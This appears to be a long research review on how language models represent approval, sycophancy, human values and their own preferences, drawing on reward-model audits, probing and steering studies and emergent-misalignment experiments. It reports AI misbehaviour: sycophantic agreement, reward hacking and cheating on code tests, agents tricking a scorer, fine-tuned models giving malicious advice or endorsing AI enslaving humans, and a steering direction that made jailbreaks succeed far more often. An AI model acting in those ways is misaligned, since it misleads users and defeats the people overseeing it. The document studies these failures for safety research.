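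Suppose a daughter tells an assistant that her father sleeps through all her visits, and asks whether his new evening tablet could be the reason. In one answer, the assistant says that it could, because some evening tablets are sedatives, and suggests asking the nurse whether he can take it after she leaves. In the other, it calls her a devoted daughter, says confidently that people his age just need more sleep, and adds twelve tips for a restful bedroom. The rater has one minute and no way to find out what the tablet is. If this rater gives 1 point for useful advice and 0.5 each for length, flattery and confidence, the first answer scores 1 and the second scores 1.5, so by the formula the rater picks the second 62% of the time.

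Training can turn this mild preference into a fixed habit. The model that best satisfies the training objective multiplies the original odds of the second answer over the first by *e^((r_B − r_A)/β)*. With *β* = 0.1, a difference of 0.5 multiplies the odds by *e*⁵, or about 148. If the two answers were equally likely before training and were the only ones available, the model would give the flattering one 99% of the time, even though the father would still sleep through the visits.

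### What the ratings contain

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven feedback datasets for such habits without deciding in advance what to look for. They used an embedding model to turn each answer into a vector, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair of answers, and trained a small SAE on the differences. The SAE had 32 features, about four of them active for any pair, and a language model described each feature in words. The SAE's input came only from the text of the answers, so the results describe the feedback data, not the internals of any model trained on it.

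To find out which features raters favour, they fitted a regression for each one:

*P(A chosen) = σ(α + b·z + c·ℓ)*

Here *z* is how much more of the feature answer A has, *ℓ* is the difference in word count, and *σ(x)* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ). Including *ℓ* stops a feature from getting credit just because long answers tend to have it. Together, the features predicted raters' choices with an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. Chance is 0.5, so a short list of readable features achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance.

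The table gives some of the features and how much each changed an answer's chance of winning.

| Source of the ratings | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, where users vote on chatbots | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
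| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |

Several of these preferences would work against the daughter, because the best answer for her was short, plain and tentative. The effects are correlations, and Movva and colleagues say they cannot be certain that the features themselves caused the choices.

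The sustainability result shows how easily someone could mistake approval for a value. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the questions. The raters were marking down off-topic answers. Hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the Community Alignment raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn that sustainability is bad, and penalize it in answers to questions where it matters.

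Approval also depends on who the raters are. Flippant jokes raise an answer's approval on Reddit and LMArena but lower it in HH-RLHF. Even within Community Alignment, where most raters strongly prefer bulleted lists, the researchers estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs. Developers often mix several datasets, so a direction for "approved" in the resulting model may average the preferences of groups that disagree.

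Ratings also can't show what people think of a feature that never differs between the answers being compared. If both answers in every pair recommend the sedative, the ratings can't show that residents would rather be awake. Movva and colleagues call the features that do vary a dataset's "measurable preferences". In two of their datasets, raters got the same instructions to discuss values, but the answers in one came from 21 different models, while those in the other came from a single model asked for four answers with diverse values. Answers in the first differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Those in the second differed more in what they recommended. The second kind of dataset, with style held constant, would be better for training a values probe.

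A reward model trained on LMArena votes picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of safety tests, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers then reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs that most clearly contrasted a refusal with an unsafe answer. Accuracy on the safety tests rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tests. The researchers could make this correction only because they had already decided that those votes were wrong, which they could not have learned from the votes alone.

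### Inside reward models

A reward model is usually a language model with its last step replaced by one that outputs a single number. In the simplest design, that number is *r = w·h + b*, where *h* is the final activation, so *w* is the direction for predicted approval. Researchers don't have to search for this direction, as they usually do for other proxies.

The score is a single number, but the activation it is computed from can contain much more information. Suppose *w* weights an answer's quality *q* and polish *s* equally, so that *r = q + s*. A useful answer with *q* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.1 scores 0.9, and so does an empty but polished one with *q* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.8. A probe that reads *q − s* from the same activations gives +0.7 for the first and −0.7 for the second.

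#### Removing a taste for formatting

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove reward models' preference for formatted text. They made 500 pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair had the same words, but one was in Markdown (a simple code for headings, lists and bold type) and the other was in plain text. They looked for SAE features that were consistently more active on the Markdown version, and set the top ten to zero while the reward model ran. Most of the candidate features were in the second to fourth layers, and one responded to the asterisks that mark bold type.

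They tested the edit on a benchmark that pairs right answers with wrong ones. The wrong answer has the better formatting in Hard pairs, the right answer does in Easy pairs, and both have the same formatting in Normal pairs. Averaged over six reward models, the edit raised accuracy on Hard pairs from 46.2% to 53.5%, lowered it on Easy pairs from 88.1% to 83.0%, and left it almost unchanged on Normal pairs. The loss on Easy pairs is expected if a model can no longer use formatting as a shortcut. But a model that ignored style completely should do equally well on Easy and Hard pairs, and the gap only narrowed from 42 points to 30.

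For comparison, the team subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain activations. The reward models' overall accuracy fell from between 67% and 71% to between 48% and 60%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the average difference mixes formatting with quality, so SAEs are necessary. The mixing is plausible, because a difference of means easily picks up correlated concepts. But the comparison was uneven, because zeroing a feature changes an activation only where that feature is active, whereas the subtraction took the same full-strength vector from every text, formatted or not. Two of the models then got about 81% of Hard pairs right and only 20% of Easy ones, so they may have been scoring plain text higher. A weaker subtraction might have done much better.

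#### Editing the score itself

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, left the activations alone and edited *w*. For each of several attributes, including length, confidence and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), they trained one coordinate of an SAE-like network to follow that attribute. They then found the direction *C* in which activations change as the coordinate rises, and reduced the part of *w* that lies along it:

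*w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C*

With *λ* = 1, *w′* is perpendicular to *C*, so moving an activation along *C* no longer changes the score. For each new dataset, the method picks the attributes that most affect the scores there, without using data on which answers people preferred.

Across five reward models, combining several edits raised accuracy on the same Hard pairs from 52.5% to 60.8%, and on a general test of biases from 67.0% to 73.9%. The largest gain, from 32.8% to 50.8%, came on pairs where style conflicts with what people chose. However, 50.8% is about chance. The edits stopped style from misleading the models on these pairs, but the models still couldn't tell which answer was better.

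The effects of the edits carried over to models trained on the reward model's scores. Training Qwen3-4B with the original reward model lengthened its average answer from 274 to 331 words and slightly raised its sycophancy. With the edited reward model, answers averaged 285 words and sycophancy fell below its starting level. Claude Sonnet 5, which judged the answers, also rated their quality slightly higher. In a second model, sycophancy fell in the same way and quality was unchanged.

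The names of the edits are less reliable than their effects. On held-out pairs, the coordinates had an average correlation of only 0.55 with the attributes they were supposed to measure, so most of the variation in a coordinate named "confidence" could come from something else. For an ordinary SAE, the average was 0.26. Liu and colleagues also tried editing *w* along the vectors that their network uses to write each attribute back into an activation. The average gains were at most 0.6 points, another case where a direction that describes a concept works poorly for changing behaviour.

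#### High scores earned and unearned

Both methods need someone to name the bias first. Beigi and colleagues instead trained one model, the Hacker, to find any answers that a fixed reward model overrates. A small network, the Auditor, learned to distinguish these answers from good ones using the reward model's final activations. The Hacker received extra reward for fooling the Auditor, so both improved together.

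The researchers then took 500 genuine answers and 500 exploitative ones, all with rewards above 0.85. Average rewards were nearly the same, at 0.91 and 0.89, partly because of that cutoff. The Auditor gave the genuine answers an average probability of 0.89 of being genuine and the exploitative ones 0.21. GPT-4, which read only the text, gave averages of 0.78 and 0.34. So the activations seem to contain a distinction that the reward does not capture, as in the example of quality and polish.

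The genuine answers came from an existing dataset and the exploits from a model trained to exploit, so the Auditor could have learned to recognise the source of an answer instead of the exploit. The second stage of the experiment, in which the Auditor reduced the reward for suspicious answers while a new model trained, makes this less likely to be the full explanation. Llama-3.1-8B's sycophancy rate was 36.4%, compared with 67.6% under ordinary training, with almost no loss of helpfulness. In programming tasks, 18.4% of solutions cheated the tests, compared with 56.9% under ordinary training, and the model solved slightly more problems honestly. Every answer in this stage came from the model in training, so telling a dataset from a model would not have helped the Auditor, though favouring answers that resembled the dataset might have. Drawing both the genuine answers and the exploits from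 the same model would be a cleaner test.

The Auditor did not find one general signal for undeserved approval. When trained on sycophancy and tested on excessive length, or the reverse, it scored an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer between either of these and cheating in code gave only 0.55 to 0.62. Its examples of good answers were ones that raters had preferred and the researchers had then checked against measures of success for each task, but no such measure exists for the daughter's question.

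#### Approval inside the main model

These studies examined the model that gives the scores. The model trained on those scores may have its own representation of approval, which researchers know less about. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues trained probes on SAE features of small fine-tuned models to estimate the feedback that a text would have earned. In one task, the reward was the sum of the sentiment ratings of the text's words, scaled and capped, so approval and sentiment were identical by design. They reasoned that in a large, varied dataset, only the intended feature would fit the labels. That assumption fails for a near-miss proxy, which fits almost as well however large the dataset is.

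More recent work has the same gap. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trains probes at each layer to tell chosen answers from rejected ones, with no separate label for what the user wanted. Such a probe measures approval along with anything else the chosen answers have in common. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies had predicted rewards from models' activations without identifying how the models organise that information.

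### Agreeing with someone who is wrong

Sycophancy is the best-studied case in which the response that wins approval is not the better one. A sycophantic model agrees with a user's false claim even though it has learned that the claim is false. Researchers can check factual claims against known answers, so they can easily build crossed examples.

#### Agreement, true agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used simple arithmetic and eight sets of basic facts. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody had suggested an answer, which rules out agreement through ignorance. They then varied whether the user's claim was true:

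| | User says 18 − 12 = 6 | User says 18 − 12 = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Model disagrees | Mistaken disagreement | Correct disagreement |

They also varied whether the reply praised the user, with phrases such as "You are brilliant". For each behaviour (the two kinds of agreement, and praise), they subtracted the average activation without the behaviour from the average with it.

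In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to 0.07, and in the middle layers the directions separated the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Four other models, from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families, showed a similar pattern.

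This geometry does not require a signal specific to sycophancy, because the two kinds of agreement also differ in whether the claim is true. Suppose the model stores "I am agreeing" with strength *p* and "the claim is true" with strength *q*, along perpendicular directions. With equal numbers of all four cases in the table, the direction for genuine agreement is proportional to (*p*, *q*) and the one for sycophantic agreement to (*p*, −*q*). Their cosine is

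*(p² − q²) / (p² + q²)*

If the early layers do not yet represent whether the claim is true, *q* is 0 and the cosine is 1. Once the two signals are equally strong, the cosine is 0. Two ordinary signals therefore reproduce the published numbers. That would still be a useful finding, because it would mean the model represents the user's mistake even while its output agrees with the user.

The main steering results have a similar weakness. Before steering, the model agreed with all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. The researchers then steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down, and in each case only the intended behaviour changed much. A single control for agreement would give the same result. Turning it up could only add agreement with false claims, because the model already agreed with all the true ones, and turning it down could remove little except agreement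 with true claims.

A harder test avoids this problem. On questions about popular misconceptions, 49.8% of the unsteered model's outputs agreed with a user's misinformation and 6.2% correctly agreed with a true claim, so steering could raise or lower either rate. Steering towards sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as any other, and steering towards genuine agreement changed that behaviour 2.9 times as much as any other. These ratios are the better evidence that the two kinds of agreement can be controlled separately. The evidence that praise can be controlled separately is stronger still. Steering Qwen3-30B towards praise changed the rate of praise by 9.3 points on average across layers and the rates of the two kinds of agreement by at most 0.4, although there was room for one to fall or the other to rise.

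The researchers measured steering on questions they had not used to build the directions. They also used test data when they deleted the directions for one behaviour and tried to detect the others. In later layers, detection failed only for the deleted behaviour. They are less explicit about which examples they scored for the layer-by-layer AUROC.

#### Three motives for the same answer

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) asked whether a model distinguishes between different reasons for agreeing. They used system prompts, the standing instructions given before a conversation, to assign Gemma-2-9B one of three characters. One agrees out of warmth, one flatters to win approval, and one avoids conflict. Each character responded to the same 948 situations involving social pressure.

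The answers looked alike, and GPT-4o-mini sorted them into five groups (the three characters, a neutral condition and an instruction not to be sycophantic) with 57.8% accuracy. From layer 14 onwards, linear probes on the activations classified test examples with 100% accuracy. These figures aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4o-mini was given only the answers, while the activations came from a model that had just been given a description of its character. A probe could succeed by detecting that description, as probes for deception did when instructions revealed the correct label.

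Jain and colleagues therefore removed the characters, so that only the situations indicated a motive. In five-fold cross-validation, which tests on examples left out of training, the probes reached 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But the situations now differed between the groups, and the researchers acknowledge that the probes may reflect regularities in that text. Testing on held-out situations cannot rule this out, because they share those regularities.

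Transfer between the two set-ups was poor at first, but after the researchers removed a constant offset caused by the character prompts, accuracy reached 81.7% at layer 22. A probe that detected only the wording of the character descriptions could not have reached this accuracy, so the model seems to represent something common to being told to flatter and being in a situation that invites flattery.

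Jain and colleagues also tested whether these directions affect the model's behaviour. Adding them to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the shift in behaviour for flattery, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing them from a sycophantic run changed its output very little. The directions are enough to produce flattery, but the model must also have other ways to produce it.

#### Facts and opinions

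An opinion has no answer key, which makes it closer to a value than a factual claim is. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares giving way on facts with giving way on opinions. In each conversation, the model corrected a false claim or took a neutral stance on an opinion before the user pushed back. GPT-5 labelled the model's next reply as giving way or holding firm. The researchers balanced the two groups of replies for length, then trained probes on facts to detect giving way on opinions, and vice versa.

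The table gives the AUROC on test examples.

| Model | Trained and tested on facts | Trained on facts, tested on opinions | Trained and tested on opinions | Trained on opinions, tested on facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The steering directions for facts and opinions had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama, which suggests that Gemma represents the two together and Llama represents them largely separately. Using two separate directions, the researchers could reduce Llama's sycophancy to 9% on facts and 7% on opinions before its replies got worse, compared with 11% and 14% using one combined direction.

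GPT-5's labels were probably right most of the time, since a person who checked 100 examples agreed with 88. Baez and colleagues warn that any small differences that remain between the datasets could make two subtypes look more distinct than they are. The activations also came from the end of the finished reply, so a probe might be detecting the words the model used to give in. Still, the researchers used the same method on both models, and the contrast between them is large. A separation found in one model may not exist in another, so researchers would have to repeat any test for human values on each model they wanted to use.

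### From correct answers to values

Vennemeyer and colleagues could check that a model knew the right answer by asking it the question when no user had suggested an answer. A researcher could ask a model what care-home residents value in the same neutral way, but raters would already have trained the model, and there would be no independent check, such as arithmetic, to show whether its reply was a sincere estimate or another pleasing answer. Testing opinions the way Baez and colleagues did doesn't solve this problem. They counted a reply as sycophantic if the model abandoned its neutral stance, which measures consistency, and a model could consistently express a view that raters had liked from the start.

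No published study from 2026 appears to have trained probes on text in which what a grader rewards and what the user wants vary independently. There is reason to think that models represent their graders. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, found that for the OpenAI agents that attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, learning to trick the scorer seemed to matter more than finding legitimate solutions. Models' outputs will not reliably reveal when they are representing a grader. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) checked 3,000 outputs from each of six models for any mention of being tested and found none in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs.

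Kwon's messages, in which people share something they made and want either recognition or criticism, are an easy starting point. Researchers could add a sentence about a grader who rewards either warmth or fault-finding, and use all four combinations of sender and grader. They would train one probe to predict what the sender wants and another to predict what the grader rewards, and neither probe's output should vary with the other's label. They could then intervene on each direction separately, as with the residents' evening and the inspector's score.

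This would separate approval from what a person wants at the moment, which may still differ from what they value. To separate approval from values, the story has to include a fact that matters to the person and that the grader may or may not see. In the daughter's case, the story could tell the reader that the tablet is a sedative and that her father would hate to miss her visits. The grader would see the medication record in half the versions and only the daughter's question in the other half. A reading of approval should change with what the grader can see, while a reading of what the father values should stay the same. Additional versions, in which the tablet really is a vitamin, would check that the reading of the father's values responds to the facts.

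A reward model would be a good place to run this experiment first, because *w* gives the exact direction of predicted approval. Researchers could remove the part of each activation that lies along *w* and see whether a probe can still read what the father values. They could not simply reuse *w* in the main model, even if both models started from the same network. Sun and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the original language model reconstructed a reward model's activations well only in its first ten layers, after which the two models had diverged.

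Better raters, like the inspectors who read the medication records, would make approval a safer target. Approval would also differ from human values in fewer cases, and in those cases even these raters would be wrong.

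## What people value and what the model itself prefers

Raters shape what a model tends to choose, but the finished model makes its choices without them. Those choices reveal the model's own preferences, the last of the five concepts in the care-home example. In a helpful assistant, these preferences may look much like concern for what people value.

### Knowing a value and having one

An anthropologist who has lived for years in a whaling village may know exactly what its people value, well enough to predict who will get the first cut of meat and which insult will end a friendship, and may still think whaling is cruel. The anthropologist's field notes would be accurate even though he or she would make different choices.

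A descriptive representation records what something is like, while an evaluative representation records how favourable it is to whoever is choosing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ice cream, which a model could represent as cold (descriptive) or as good (evaluative). "These villagers prize whale meat" and "these residents want to be awake for visits" are both descriptive, even though they are about values. A model's concept of human values is therefore descriptive knowledge, while its own preferences are evaluative.

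The two are hard to tell apart in a model that shares people's values. Let *v* be +1 if people value an outcome and −1 if they do not. Let *c* be +1 if the character the model is playing shares people's values and −1 if its values are the opposite. The character's preference is then

*p = c·v*

If every example comes from a helpful assistant, *c* is always +1, so *p* always equals *v*. Researchers have to change the character to separate *p* from *v*.

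### A direction for the model's preferences

Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B two tasks at a time, such as a maths problem and a request for a story, and let it choose which to complete. From many such choices they gave each of 6,000 tasks a score *μ*, called its utility. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the same project, gives the formula:

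*P(A chosen over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)*

Here *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution, so the model chooses A 50% of the time if the utilities are equal and 84% of the time if A's is higher by 1.

The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the activation at the end of a prompt containing only that task. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87, and at 0.83 when the tasks came from topics left out of training. The figures for Qwen-3.5-122B were 0.94 and 0.87.

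A purely descriptive probe could also do well on this test. If a model usually chooses maths, a probe that detects maths will predict many of its choices. The researchers trained a second probe on vectors from a text encoder, a separate network that represents what a text is about but plays no part in the choices. This probe predicted utilities less well than the probes on the models' own activations.

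They also changed the model's preferences without changing the tasks. When they told the model "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese", the change in the probe's score for tasks about the named subject correlated at about 0.95 with the change in the model's choices. In a finer test, they gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed one sentence so that the person was either fascinated or bored by some subject. The probe ranked the task on that subject first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons.

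Steering strongly affected Gemma's choices between tasks. The researchers added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. As the steering strength increased from −6% to +6% of the average activation's length, the chance that Gemma chose the task with the added direction rose from about 1% to 99%. A random direction had no effect. The researchers chose the 6% limit after seeing the results. In the earlier report, which used a different set-up, steering moved choices by only about 17 percentage points.

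When the researchers removed this direction, Gemma's choice changed in 1% to 2% of pairs, while removing a random direction changed 4% to 25% of choices. They suggest that the choice also depends on many other directions. In a small pilot on Qwen, steering at a similar strength moved choices by at most about 6 points, even though the probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's.

### The same direction in an evil character

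The researchers next asked Gemma to play Damien Kross, a sadist. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, supplied a reply that carried out each request, and read the probe at the end of each reply. The table gives the average probe score for harmful replies minus the average for harmless ones.

| | Playing the usual assistant | Playing the evil character |
|---|---|---|
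| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

With the character prompt, the direction that had scored harmful replies lower scored them higher, but only in Gemma and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message in Gemma, and at both points in Qwen, the gap narrowed but did not reverse. The text encoder's gap shrank by two thirds but did not reverse either, so the wording of the character prompt may explain part of the change in Gemma but not the reversal.

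The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. A probe that had learned only the assistant's tastes should therefore predict the evil character's choices slightly worse than chance. Instead, when the probe trained on the assistant was run on the evil character's activations, its predictions had a correlation of +0.24 with that character's utilities. For all 42 ways of training a probe on one of seven characters and testing it on another, the probe did better than the similarity between the two characters' tastes would predict.

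A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation, and the result depends on the set-up. The earlier report found −0.16 for a sadist with the same name. When Gilg and colleagues trained a sadist into Qwen's weights instead of describing one in a prompt, the assistant's probe scored −0.10. Other researchers had trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B to hide malice in helpful-sounding advice. That version's preferences had a correlation of −0.14 with the original model's, but the probe scored +0.25 in it.

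Steering transferred better than prediction did. On average across six characters, steering with the assistant's direction moved the chance of choosing the steered task from about 5% to 95%. It could make the evil character choose harmless tasks, so it does not simply make the model follow its character prompt more closely.

### Why this direction is a poor target

The evidence from Gemma suggests that the direction represents something like "good to whoever is speaking". It works like the phrase "my favourite", which has the same meaning for everyone but refers to different things depending on who says it. When the speaker is a helpful assistant, the direction gives high scores to much of what people value, but when the speaker is Damien Kross, it gives high scores to people's suffering.

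In the notation above, the probe has found *p*, not *v*. If developers retargeted a system's search at this direction, the goal would depend on which character the system was playing, so a prompt that changed the character could also change the goal. This could happen even if the probe were highly accurate. If the model plays a helpful assistant in 99% of conversations and a sadist in the rest, *p* matches *v* in 99% of conversations and is its exact opposite in the other 1%, where a mistake would do the most damage.

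Even when the character never changes, the direction is also flawed because it measures which tasks the model prefers, and these can differ from the tasks people need done. According to the earlier report, Gemma strongly prefers maths and fiction, but someone who needs her father's medication list typed up needs the list more than a short story.

Despite the reversal, the model's activations must still contain information about harm, because a model playing a sadist has to distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones in order to prefer them. A direction for human values would have to use that information in the same way whichever character the model was playing. Researchers could look for such a direction by varying the character and the residents' wishes independently. The table shows how each kind of direction should score a round of sedatives.

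| What the residents want | Character the model plays | Human values | Character's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| To stay awake | Caring nurse | Against | Against |
| To stay awake | Sadist | Against | For |
| To sleep | Caring nurse | For | For |
| To sleep | Sadist | For | Against |

The base version of Gemma, before assistant training, may be a good place to start. A probe on its activations predicted the finished assistant's preferences with a correlation of 0.63, although a base model does not have preferences in the same way. The earlier report gives two possible explanations. A network may learn to track what the current character values by predicting text, or it may have descriptive features that tend to accompany preferences, such as "this action leads to food". If the second explanation is right, a base model resembles the anthropologist, and assistant training later leads it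 to use its knowledge to make choices.

### Values expressed with and without instructions

A model can express a value because its training inclined it to, or because a prompt told it to. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked whether the two kinds of expression depend on the same internal directions. They had models answer 26,334 real user questions related to Schwartz's ten values, once without instructions and once with an instruction to prioritise a value. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each answer expressed the value. For each value and condition, they subtracted the average activation for answers that did not express the value from the average for answers that did.

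The unprompted and prompted directions overlapped for each value. The part they shared reproduced Schwartz's circle fairly well across the ten values, but the contrast between them did not. Steering Qwen2.5-7B along either direction made it express the value more strongly. The table gives the average gain over ten values and five languages.

| Direction | Six-point questionnaire | Free answers, scored out of 10 |
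|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Unprompted, without its overlap with prompted | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without its overlap with unprompted | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Removing the overlap between the two directions eliminated most of the unprompted direction's effect on questionnaire answers but left most of the prompted direction's effect intact. In free answers, what remained of each direction had about equally strong effects. The prompted direction's advantage may therefore have more to do with how models fill in questionnaires than with values.

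Han and colleagues found a likely source of that advantage. When they subtracted the unprompted direction from the prompted one for each of the ten values, the differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.48. Steering along the average of these differences made models follow other instructions more closely, including instructions about grammatical gender in translations. On one test set of prompts designed to extract harmful answers, it also raised the success rate against Llama-3.1-8B from 13% to 97%. Instructing a model to value something therefore adds a general signal for following instructions, which a values probe trained on instructed characters would probably pick up.

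Steering with the part found only in the unprompted direction produced more varied wording than steering with its prompted counterpart. For achievement, the unprompted part gave answers that often used "provide" and "consider", while the prompted part gave "achieve" and "excellence". The neurons most associated with the unprompted part responded to personal projects, effort and setbacks, even when the text did not name the value.

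These neurons may respond to the user's situation instead of the model's values. The unprompted answers that expressed achievement and those that didn't came partly from different questions, and almost anyone asked about a stalled project would probably talk about achievement. Comparing several answers to the same question would remove this difference. Even then, the direction would show which values the model expresses, which may not be the values it holds. The anthropologist could write a moving speech in praise of whaling, on request or out of politeness, and the speech wouldn't show what either the anthropologist or the villagers value.

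### Evidence for a general good-to-bad direction

Emergent misalignment (Betley, Warncke and Sztyber-Betley, 2026, *Nature*) is the best-known evidence that good and bad behaviour in different areas are connected inside a model. In the original experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans when asked questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

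In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause of emergent misalignment. They compared GPT-4o's SAE features before and after training on bad code or bad advice, picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most, and steered with each. Of the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly, the strongest was most active on speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. The increase in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones.

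The ten features did not all have the same effect. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase errors. If the model had only one scale from good to bad, any feature that moved it along that scale should have produced the same mix of faults.

A later study challenges the idea of one direction more directly. Earlier work had found that models trained on different bad datasets developed very similar misalignment directions, with cosines mostly above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, point out that those datasets all consisted of advice. In Olmo-3.1-32B, they found a cosine of 0.77 between the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. They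 then tried removing each direction from the model trained on medical advice:

| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| The model's own misalignment direction | 1.3% |
| The direction from the insecure-code model | 15.3% |

A shared component could be hard to see in the cosines if the difference between code and advice outweighed it. But that would not explain why removing the code model's direction made the other model *worse*.

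Li and colleagues also predicted which questions would draw misaligned answers. The closer a question's activations in the original model were to those of the bad training data, the more harmful the trained model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, but this was measured at the best layer on averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so it overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer. Models that were only prompted to act evil did not consistently show this pattern. The researchers conclude that the training had not simply activated an evil character.

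### Whether good traits are bound together

Eliezer Yudkowsky called the original experiment possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far. In a comment that thezvi quotes in *On Emergent Misalignment*, he suggested that "all good things are successfully getting tangled up with each other" in a central preference vector. If training a model to write bad code makes it cruel, training it to write good code might help make it kind. The vector might even be close to a general concept of good. Yudkowsky expected this to keep AI systems useful for longer, but not to change how a superintelligence would eventually behave.

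Wang and colleagues found some support for this hope. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of its misalignment, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But this returned the model to roughly where it had started, without making it better in ways nobody had trained.

On a sceptical reading, the direction describes a type of character. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, casts doubt on whether the "goodness" direction matches real goodness. The direction might, for example, give too much weight to social consensus. The page also says that a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it, just as the anthropologist can understand a value without sharing it.

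The sceptics' best evidence comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same replies twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the replies were identical, the differences in activation reflected the speaker's description and not the advice. Nadaf extracted the main directions of difference in each of four subject areas, including code, and found that the directions from different areas overlapped far more than chance would explain.

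Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations while training the model on bad advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, which had not been trained on bad advice, raised misalignment from zero to as much as 45.4%. A representation of the speaker's character was therefore enough to produce broad misalignment in this model. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, and Nadaf did not test whether the model had lost a tendency to misbehave or the ability to represent a bad character at all.

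Nadaf's results can be reconciled with those of Li and colleagues if a model represents reckless speakers in much the same way across subjects before it is trained, and each bad dataset then changes it in other ways. This is only a possibility, because Li and colleagues compared misalignment directions in different models from Nadaf's and used a different method.

Training on harmless but disreputable material is another way to compare the two readings. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff trained models to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and found that they became misaligned. Further tests indicated that the tastes' unpopularity was the cause. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* reports the same effect from training on answers that mention excrement for no reason. Because the material is harmless, these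 results suggest that models associate misbehaviour with being the sort of character people disapprove of. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* reports that training on swearing produces a different sort of bad character from training on insecure code.

The character does not have to be an obvious villain. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong advice. The character can also be inconsistent. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on six kinds of bad data in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned.

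### Experiments that could decide between the readings

The security-class control fits both readings. A student who asks for insecure code gets what they want, and the assistant who provides it is not being malicious. To tell the readings apart, researchers need training data in which harm and bad character occur separately. They could train one model on the sincere advice of a kindly doctor from 1850, much of it dangerous, and another on sound advice from a sneering doctor who despises the patients. The first model should become more broadly misaligned if the direction concerns what happens to people, and the second should if it concerns the type of character.

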